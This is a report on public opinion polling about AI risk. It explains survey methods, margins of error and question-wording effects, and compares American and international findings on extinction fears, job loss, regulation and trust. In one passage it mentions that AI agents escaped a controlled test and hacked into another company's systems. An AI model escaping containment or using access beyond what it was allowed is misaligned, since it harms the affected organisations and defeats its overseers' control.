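# Public attitudes to AI risk and how people respond to information about it

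## What AI risk means and how a poll turns opinion into a number

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising a face. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken questions. Companies also use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision.

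AI risk is any harm that AI might cause. It includes existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. It also includes near-term harms, which are already occurring or likely to occur soon, such as job loss, fraud and harm to children.

Opinion polls are the main evidence on what the public thinks about these dangers. Most of the good ones are American, and it is uncertain how far their results hold elsewhere. Between late May and October 2026, polls that asked Americans about AI and the survival of humanity produced figures ranging from 27% to 73%. Most of that spread comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they counted.

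### The harms people have in mind

Misuse is harm that people do with AI as their tool, such as a fraudster who clones a relative's voice or a hacker who uses a model to write an attack. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Job loss can follow even when AI works as its makers hoped. Damage to relationships is slower and harder to measure; the fear is that people who turn to chatbots for company or advice will drift apart. Loss of control means that AI systems do something their operators do not want and cannot stop. Extinction is the worst outcome. A person might use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, or an uncontrolled AI system might do the killing.

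Real cases do not always fit a single category of risk. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some people will classify the incident as an accident and others as a loss of control.

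Some polls make respondents choose between human misuse of AI and AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. So a respondent who fears that AI will end the human race may be picturing a terrorist using AI rather than a rogue AI.

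People's answers also depend heavily on which harm the pollster names. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans to rate a list of dangers from the growth of AI. According to ABC's account of the results in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. When a question asks only about "AI" in general, each person has to decide which danger to consider.

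### Worry, likelihood, salience and policy

The word "concern" can cover several attitudes. Worry is how troubled a person feels. Judged likelihood is how probable they think the harm is. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others, which is different from how worried they say they are once a pollster brings it up. Policy preference is what they want done.

People can worry about a danger without thinking it likely, think it likely without worrying, or support regulating it without being afraid. A parent can lie awake over a danger she knows is remote, because it would be terrible. Someone else can tell a pollster that human extinction is likely and then not think about it again. Many people support fire regulations without being afraid of fire.

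Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. When Ipsos (2026) did so for the news agency Reuters in August, 22% of Americans chose the economy, unemployment and jobs. The published results name fourteen problems, and AI is not one of them. Anyone who puts AI first must be in the 7% under "other" or the 22% who chose the economy and jobs, and the results don't show which.

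Public support for restricting AI depends on which policy a poll asks about. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 48% of respondents to a poll for Politico that month wanted a pause. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. A person could hold all three views at once, and none of them shows how worried that person is.

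### Whom a poll reaches

A probability sample of one or two thousand people, in which the pollster selects people at random and nobody can volunteer, can represent a whole country. Quinnipiac draws its sample by telephoning randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Most of its competitors now use postal addresses to recruit a standing panel, whose members answer many surveys online.

Ipsos runs one of these, called KnowledgePanel. Pew Research Center's *Ipsos KnowledgePanel and Omnibus methodology* (2026) explains that Ipsos draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list, then sends an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and another letter. If a household does not reply, Ipsos telephones it if it can match a number to the address. Households without an internet connection get a device and free service, because a panel of only people already online would leave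 out a group with its own views on technology.

Random selection still depends on people agreeing to take part, and few do. For a survey in autumn 2026, Pew Research Center invited 5,835 members of its panel and 5,062 answered, a response rate of 87% (*The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). The rate drops to 3% when Pew also counts everybody who turned down the original invitation or has since left the panel. The people who stay may differ from those who never replied.

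An opt-in panel starts with a pool of people who signed themselves up, often for small payments. The pollster then tries to make the pool resemble the population. For example, *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which the online polling company YouGov interviewed 1,045 people and narrowed them to 1,000 who resembled a target sample in gender, age, race and education. YouGov had built the target sample from government and election data.

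Pollsters then weight the responses in both kinds of poll. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. Quinnipiac University (2026) weights its national samples by region, gender, age, education, race, party and the result of the 2024 presidential election.

Weighting corrects only for things the pollster has measured. This matters for polls about AI because people who use it answer differently from people who don't. In an April 2023 survey of its opt-in panel, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Suppose an online panel has ten more frequent users per hundred members than the country does, and ten fewer people who never use AI. That difference alone would raise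 the panel's figure for extinction concern by about 2.6 points, and weighting by age or education would not reliably remove the error.

### The margin of error

Even results from a perfectly random sample vary by chance. The usual margin of error, at the 95% level, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people who answered. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure.

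In the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.67 gives 0.2211. Dividing that by 2,545 and taking the square root gives 0.0093, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Chance alone therefore leaves a range of roughly 31% to 35%. The Pulse of NH reports that several questions went to only half the sample, for which the same calculation gives about 2.6 points.

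Weighting widens a poll's margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others holds less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Pollsters express this loss as a design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has a design effect of 1.67. Without weights, its largest possible margin would be 2.7 points. Multiplying by the square root of 1.67 raises that to about 3.5 points, which makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

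Small groups within a poll have wider margins of error than the full sample. In its August survey of 1,215 people, Ipsos gave a margin of 2.9 points for the whole sample and 5.6 points for the 324 Republicans. A five-point gap between the parties in a poll of that size may be due to chance alone.

The formula is less justified for an opt-in panel, because its members were not drawn at random. YouGov and its clients still publish margins of error for these panels, but the margins are only as good as the matching and weighting behind them. No margin of error accounts for a badly worded question. Sampling error is rarely the main reason that polls about AI differ. In its notes to an April poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, Ipsos (2026) warns about polls in general that "Sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls."

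### What happens when people can choose the middle

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. All five used probability samples. Roser wrote it for Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on large global problems.

Roser left out the many polls from opt-in panels because the method can go badly wrong. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. This extreme example does not prove that every opt-in figure about AI is off by as much, but it does show that the error can be far larger than any published margin of error.

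All five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The size of the gap depends on the answers offered. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In that survey, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup also offered a middle answer, and 9% were positive in its survey as well. Ipsos asked people to call AI either good or bad for society, and 57% said bad while 42% said good. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

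The positive share runs from 9% to 42%, while the negative share in the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos polls stays between 52% and 57%. Many people who choose the middle answer may be mildly favourable and say so when they have to pick a side, but this is a guess, because the questions also differ in other ways. A writer who reports only one ratio is being selective, since "five to one against AI" and "four to three against AI" are both fair descriptions of American opinion in 2026.

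Letting people say they are unsure can lower the percentages on both sides of a question. Ipsos also polled for Reuters in September 2026, about three weeks before its poll for ABC and The Washington Post. The Straits Times reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were not sure or did not answer.

The format of a question can also change how much concern a poll finds. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Days later, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. "Cautious" came first with 54%, and 47% ticked "concerned". The polls used different kinds of samples, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 33-point gap. Quinnipiac required everyone to answer a question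 about concern, while a mildly concerned person in YouGov's poll could tick "cautious" or "skeptical" and leave "concerned" unticked.

### Five questions about human survival

The same reading habits help with the most striking numbers in this field. Quinnipiac's September poll and the October poll from ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about AI and the fate of humanity, as did three surveys from 2026. The London firm Public First ran one for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) printed the breakdown. Ipsos ran another for Reuters, and CNA carried the Reuters story as *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The third came from The Argument, an American magazine, whose director of political data presented the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

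| Poll | Sample in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%), moderate (26%) | 63% |
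| Reuters/Ipsos | Registered voters, six days to 5 October | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | It could | 62% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction, in a list of dangers from AI | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

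Sampling error cannot explain a 46-point spread. The largest margin of error that any of these pollsters is known to have published for a full sample is Quinnipiac's, at 3.5 points.

Much of the difference comes from which answers each pollster counted. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were "somewhat" concerned, and Politico's 63% includes people who called the risk "moderate". Without those answers, Quinnipiac has 38% who were very concerned and Politico has 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain, both close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. About a third of Americans gave a strong answer in the autumn of 2026, whether the pollster asked about worry or about risk. Another quarter to a third gave a softer answer, which a headline figure may or may not include.

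The verbs explain more of the difference between the polls. A person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can truthfully say that AI "could" get out of control and risk humanity's future, but would not call extinction "likely". The Reuters/Ipsos item therefore counts nearly everyone who takes the possibility seriously, while The Argument's counts those who expect it to happen. Quinnipiac's wording is softer still, because it uses "could" and "potentially" in one clause and refers to a threat to survival, which is less severe than extinction.

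Two other differences, timing and the list of risks shown, probably matter less. The Argument polled in late spring, before several AI researchers and company heads issued public warnings in September, but ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled after those warnings and still got only 33%. Ipsos also listed extinction alongside hacking and job loss, which people can already read about in the news, so extinction may have seemed remote by comparison.

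Even the share of people who answer "likely" varies between polls. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity", nearly twice The Argument's figure some seven months later. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists other answers from the YouGov survey that give reason for caution. In that survey, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. If everyone answered both items, at least 24% called both likely. The two predictions are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Some respondents were evidently judging whether each prediction sounded plausible by itself.

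Journalists can also change the meaning of poll answers when they report them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary of its poll, in which 63% say that AI "could destroy humanity one day". Those respondents had rated the risk as moderate or higher, and some of the 22% who called it very small or nil presumably also think that it could happen. At the technology site Futurism, Landymore reported the same answers about the size of the risk under a headline about terror, which the reported questions do not measure. According to The Argument's headline, a quarter of voters "don't care". Those voters had called extinction likely but left AI out of their two most important issues, which shows low salience, though they could still care a good deal. Roser, who is careful elsewhere, makes a smaller change of this kind by treating Quinnipiac's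 73% as the share who believe there is a risk.

### Tests of wording in 2023

Pollsters have tried to find out how much their wording affects people's answers. In early April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about such a pause. The question mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported a pause. YouGov then asked how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

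Critics objected that the earlier questions had primed people to be afraid, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. This time YouGov asked about the end of humanity in general first, moved the question about a pause later, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern was again 46%, which is decent evidence that the first result did not depend on the questions before it.

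The second poll also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the pause question. Support for a pause was 57% among people given no background, 61% among those given the letter and its warning, and 60% among those given the letter and a reply from its critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each version went to only about 330 people, so two versions had to differ by seven or eight points to rule out chance, and YouGov would have missed a real effect of four or five points. Support under the letter wording fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, a larger shift than any between the three versions. Fading news coverage, the new question order or the different sample could each have caused that drop.

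Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Once it named causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The second figure, which YouGov itself found odd, should logically be no higher than the first, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons has reason to fear extinction. But a named cause gives people something to picture, so any question about "AI ending humanity" partly measures their reaction to that picture.

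Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, raised a more basic objection to the question. People can take "How concerned are you about the possibility" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny may still answer "very concerned" because the outcome is everyone's death. Later in April 2023, Rethink Priorities therefore put separate questions to 2,444 American adults recruited through the online pool Prolific. It used a statistical model to adjust the answers so that they represented the national population.

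When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, an estimated 72% of people said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. YouGov had earlier found that 44% thought extinction caused by AI was at least somewhat likely, but its question set no date. When people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

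All of these figures date from the same month. A campaigner could have reported that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI, and a sceptic that 4% thought AI the main danger, and both would have quoted a poll accurately. The separate questions are the better measure because it is clearer what each answer means. The 72% is still hard to interpret by itself because Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worry about anything else. Most people may also worry little about war from day to day.

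How a pollster describes AI can affect the results as much as the question does. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. Three months later, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of something hostile. The answer options also differed. In Monmouth's poll, 46% expected equal amounts of good and harm, while Rethink Priorities offered finer grades of good and harm, and only 19% gave a middle answer. The samples differed too, so we can't tell which difference had the largest effect.

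### Naming AI without a prompt

Every question so far mentioned AI. A stricter test is whether people name it without being prompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain and gave them three blank spaces to list the things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers checked them by hand. After weighting, an estimated 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

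In 2023, YouGov showed people a list of threats and let them pick up to three. About 17% chose AI, nearly double its share in a survey where people wrote their own answers. A list does not raise the share for every threat. Climate change scored 38% on YouGov's list, 20 points lower than in the write-in survey, partly because nearly everyone in that survey filled all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two threats each. That difference should have lowered AI's share too, but AI still scored higher on the list.

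Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. Extinction by AI may not occur to most people, though they find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and feel less of that fear when the poll lists it as an option. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show how probable the 9% thought the danger was, since a person who wrote "AI" in the third space may have been certain of it or may only have been filling the space. In an earlier, similar study, the Existential Risk Observatory found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted.

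## What people worry about, whom they trust and what they want done

When a poll gives them a list of dangers from AI, Americans rate hacking and job loss well above human extinction. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction ranked last, with 33% seeing a high risk.

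The Pulse of NH reported that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed about hacking, jobs and the loss of independent judgement. Democrats and Republicans differed on inequality, which 66% of Democrats rated a high risk, compared with 36% of Republicans.

Any such ranking depends on what the pollster puts on the list. ABC's report on its poll doesn't mention privacy, children or false information, but people tend to expect AI to harm all three when pollsters ask about them. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what effect AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years. Privacy and data security came out worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online followed at 61% negative, then jobs at 58%, the accuracy of online news at 51%, the environment at 48% and education at 40%. Similarly,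 in a larger Pew survey in February, about seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

A longer list of harms produces a different order again. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which the website Clearer Thinking showed 403 Americans descriptions of 16 possible harms in October 2025 and asked them to rate their concern about each from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, scams second, the use of AI by governments or other powerful groups for surveillance and repression third, and job loss fourth. The next eleven scored so close together that their exact order means little, and the possibility that AI systems might suffer came last by a wide margin. Participants had just read a description of each harm, so their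 ratings partly reflect how alarming the description was.

The expectation that AI will reduce jobs is one of the firmest findings, because pollsters using different methods get nearly the same number. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a June survey of Pew's online panel, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expected more and 10% expected little difference. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll of a different sample in March found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 7% expected more.

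People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about humans using the models to harm others. ABC's question about hacking does not separate the two worries, since the hacker could be a criminal using AI or an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control.

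### Companies, government and the parties

Most Americans doubt that the companies that make AI will keep it safe. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In February, about six in ten told Pew they were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The distrust extends to businesses that use AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% thought businesses were doing too little to be open about their use of AI, and 12% thought they were doing enough. Gallup (2026), which surveys attitudes to business with Bentley University, also describes public trust as low and found that young adults in particular were growing more sceptical of how businesses use AI.

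Trust in the government is no higher. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Neither party has much of an advantage. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, people could also say they trusted both parties equally. Nearly two in ten did, and about four in ten trusted neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

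Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. Annenberg's summer survey found 68% saying it had done too little, 22% saying it had done about the right amount and 8% saying it had done too much. ABC also found two-thirds saying it had done too little, and Quinnipiac found 74% saying it was not doing enough. If Pew's and Annenberg's figures describe the same population, at least 35% of Americans both want more regulation of AI and doubt that the government can regulate it well.

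Those two views can be consistent, since someone who thinks the government has neglected AI has good reason to doubt it will handle it properly. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say the government is doing too little (80% against 54% in the ABC poll) and to lack confidence in it (74% against 61% in Pew's). Some of that doubt is probably about the current administration. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

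Opinion is less settled on who should write the rules. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. Voters in a Fox News poll showed little agreement on the same point, although eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). CBS found that people wanted companies and the government to share the responsibility.

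### Slower, but not stopped

Pollsters have asked Americans about several ways to restrain AI. The results below come from AP-NORC, Pew, Reuters/Ipsos, Politico's survey with Public First, and a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, which UA.News summarises in *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

| Poll in 2026 | Cautious answer | Share | Other answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
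| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Safe and responsible development matters more | 73% | Staying ahead of other countries matters more | 23% |
| Pew, February | AI is advancing too quickly | About two-thirds | Too slowly | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About right; too slow | 27%; 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development would be good | 55% | It would be bad | 13% |
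| CNBC, October | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules | 52% | Continue, so as not to fall behind China | 32% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Pause the development of more powerful AI | 48% | Continue | 31% |

Support is highest for safety as a goal and drops to about half when the question proposes slowing or pausing AI. This pattern is common in polling because people can support a goal without accepting any sacrifice. In another example, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but the question left out what the government would have to do and what anyone would have to give up.

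Support for restraint stays near half in the last three rows, while opposition more than doubles, from 13% to 31% or 32%. Reuters and Ipsos recorded about a third of people as unsure or not answering. CNBC's question included a reason to carry on, competition with China, and many people without a firm view may accept a reason a pollster gives them. The samples also differ, so this is only a likely explanation.

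Very few people want AI stopped altogether. CBS found two main reasons in its September poll. Most Americans think the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China does, and they think AI can produce medical and scientific breakthroughs.

Concern about competition with China appears to turn people against stopping AI more than it makes them want to speed it up. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control and for protecting workers. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead, they chose safety by three to one. A person can without contradiction want the United States to keep developing AI and stay ahead of China, and still think the present pace is reckless.

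People are more hopeful about medicine. Of the 13 areas of life covered by Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. They are much less hopeful about the economy. In the ABC poll, 34% of Americans saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many new jobs. On productivity, 38% saw little or no chance of an increase, nearly twice the share who saw a big chance.

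Many people who are optimistic about AI still want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, provoke more opposition than AI development does. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building more of them in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. At least some of this opposition comes from concerns other than fear of AI. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three reasons for objecting to a local data centre, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Fear of what the computers might do was not an option, so the poll did not measure how many opponents share it.

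### Who worries more

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Fewer women than men were excited about it (31% compared with 40%).

Income is more closely tied to excitement about AI than to concern. Among people in households earning over $200,000 a year, 52% were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning under $50,000. Similar shares of the two groups were at least somewhat concerned (76% and 79%). People with a four-year degree were more likely than other adults to be excited (43% to 31%) and to be concerned (86% to 77%). In an April poll, Fox News (2026) asked voters only for their overall view of AI. Of those in households earning $100,000 or more, 54% were favourable, while 60% of women without a degree were unfavourable.

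Younger adults are at least as negative about AI as older ones, although they use it more. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Polls disagree about whether younger people are more pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found that the youngest generation was the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%, while CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect a reduction. The CBS sample came from YouGov's opt-in panel, which may attract young people who are unusually comfortable with technology.

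People who use AI a lot have a better opinion of it overall. Annenberg found in the summer that 29% of heavy users, meaning those who had used it many times or almost daily in the past month, expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in that month. But the two groups hardly differed on specific hazards, with 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expecting a negative effect on jobs, and 69% and 68% expecting one on privacy. Heavy users seem to see more benefits to set against the same harms. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users also said they were worried about AI.

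Some people avoid AI because they already dislike it, so a link between use and favorable views doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. When Pew asked adults who don't use chatbots why, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next.

These group differences are real, but they don't help much in predicting how concerned a particular person is. Clearer Thinking averaged each participant's 16 ratings into one concern score. It then used a regression to estimate how well 12 traits, including age, sex, education, income, political leaning, religiosity and self-reported knowledge of AI, together predicted that score. The traits explained 8% of the variance (how widely the scores spread around their average).

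Compared with guessing the average score for everyone, knowing all 12 traits would reduce the typical error by only about 4%, because the traits explain 8% of the variance (√(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96). Even this slightly overstates the improvement, since 12 irrelevant traits would explain about 3% of the variance by chance in a sample this small. Women and spiritual people were each slightly more concerned, and no other trait had a notable effect.

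The same arithmetic shows how the prediction can be so weak despite Quinnipiac's 12-point difference between women and men. If the two groups are equal in size, each is 6 points from the average, so the variance between them is 0.06², or 0.0036. The total variance of an answer that 38% of people give is 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236. Sex therefore accounts for roughly 1.5% of the variation in who is very concerned.

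Clearer Thinking's participants signed up through a recruitment website, and only one said they knew nothing about AI, so the study could easily have missed effects among people at the extremes. It found no link between politics and overall concern, but that result may be out of date. A year later, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the ABC poll called AI bad for society. Even with that 16-point gap, party explains less than 3% of the variation in answers among Democrats and Republicans.

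People's other beliefs about AI may be a better guide to their views on it than demographic traits. CBS reported in September that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on work, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to improve how people do their jobs (Pew, cited in The Next Web, 2026).

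A more recent survey supports Pew's result for the public. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, which covered the next ten years instead of 20, 18% of respondents expected a positive impact. Pew's result for experts is less certain. There is no complete register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so the result depends on whom Pew counted as an expert. The field has also changed a great deal since 2024.

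People can also be optimistic about AI on balance without thinking it is safe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. Someone who believes that could still expect AI to do good if it doesn't wipe out humanity, and would then tell Pew that its impact will probably be positive. One scientist's estimate is little evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, but it shows why a question about overall impact may miss a disagreement about the worst outcome.

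Experts and the public were closer in their views on control over how AI is used in their lives. Nearly half or more of each group felt they had little or no control, and more than half of each wanted more.

### The view from other countries

In June 2025, half of Americans told Pew that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed.

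Ipsos covers more countries in its yearly AI Monitor, which asks people in 32 of them whether products and services that use AI make them excited or nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports an almost even split between the two, with people in Asia and Latin America more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that Britons are much more cautious, with 62% nervous, against a 32-country average of 50%, and only 29% excited. The United States, Canada and Australia resemble Britain, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Americans were also the most likely of the 32 nationalities to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

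People who expect AI to change their lives may still dread the change, so high expectations of change aren't evidence of enthusiasm. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but that second figure could include people who dread the change.

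Western countries differ much less from one another. In a September survey for Politico, Public First interviewed over 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language site, reports that 45% to 51% of people in each country favoured a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful systems to continue. Across the six countries, 55% to 65% rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate or higher. Political divisions were sharpest in the United States, but even Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%.

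Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to distrust of institutions and a widespread belief that the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful. On this account, people expect the gains from AI to go to others. Ipsos offers this as an interpretation. It is plausible, and it fits the finding that Democrats, who have less confidence than Republicans in AI companies, are also more pessimistic about AI. But party loyalty could produce both attitudes. Testing the explanation would require comparing countries by how much their people trust institutions, and none of the five accompanying charts does this.

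People may also like AI better where they have benefited more from it. Ipsos found that 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries. The only test of this idea is a partial one, which compares users and non-users within the United States. Heavy users were less gloomy overall but expected just as much harm to jobs and privacy. People who already like AI are also more likely to take it up, so liking AI could lead to the benefits rather than result from them, in whole countries as well as in individuals.

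Part of the regional gap may come from how the surveys were done. In countries where many people are offline, online samples tend to include too many educated city-dwellers, who may be more enthusiastic about new technology than the rest of the population. People in some cultures are also more likely to agree with any statement in a survey, but that would raise both excitement and nervousness, so it cannot explain why Britons are more nervous than average and less excited. Sampling is harder to rule out, but Pew's international survey, which asked a different question, also found less concern in many countries than in the United States, so the gap is unlikely to come only from how Ipsos recruits respondents.

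## How public concern has risen, fallen and risen again

To tell whether people are becoming more worried about AI, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question over several years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes such long-run, comparable data on the subject as rare. Pollsters have asked Americans each of the six questions below at least twice.

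| Pollster | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023: 46%; November 2023: 43%; late 2024: 36%; March 2025: 37%; June 2025: 43%; April 2026: 45% |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | December 2024: 34%; March 2025: 40%; April 2025: 41%; June 2025: 47%; April 2026: 46% |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | November 2021: 37%; December 2022: 38%; August 2023: 52%; June 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |
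| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; May 2026: 39% |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | April 2025: 44%; March 2026: 55% |
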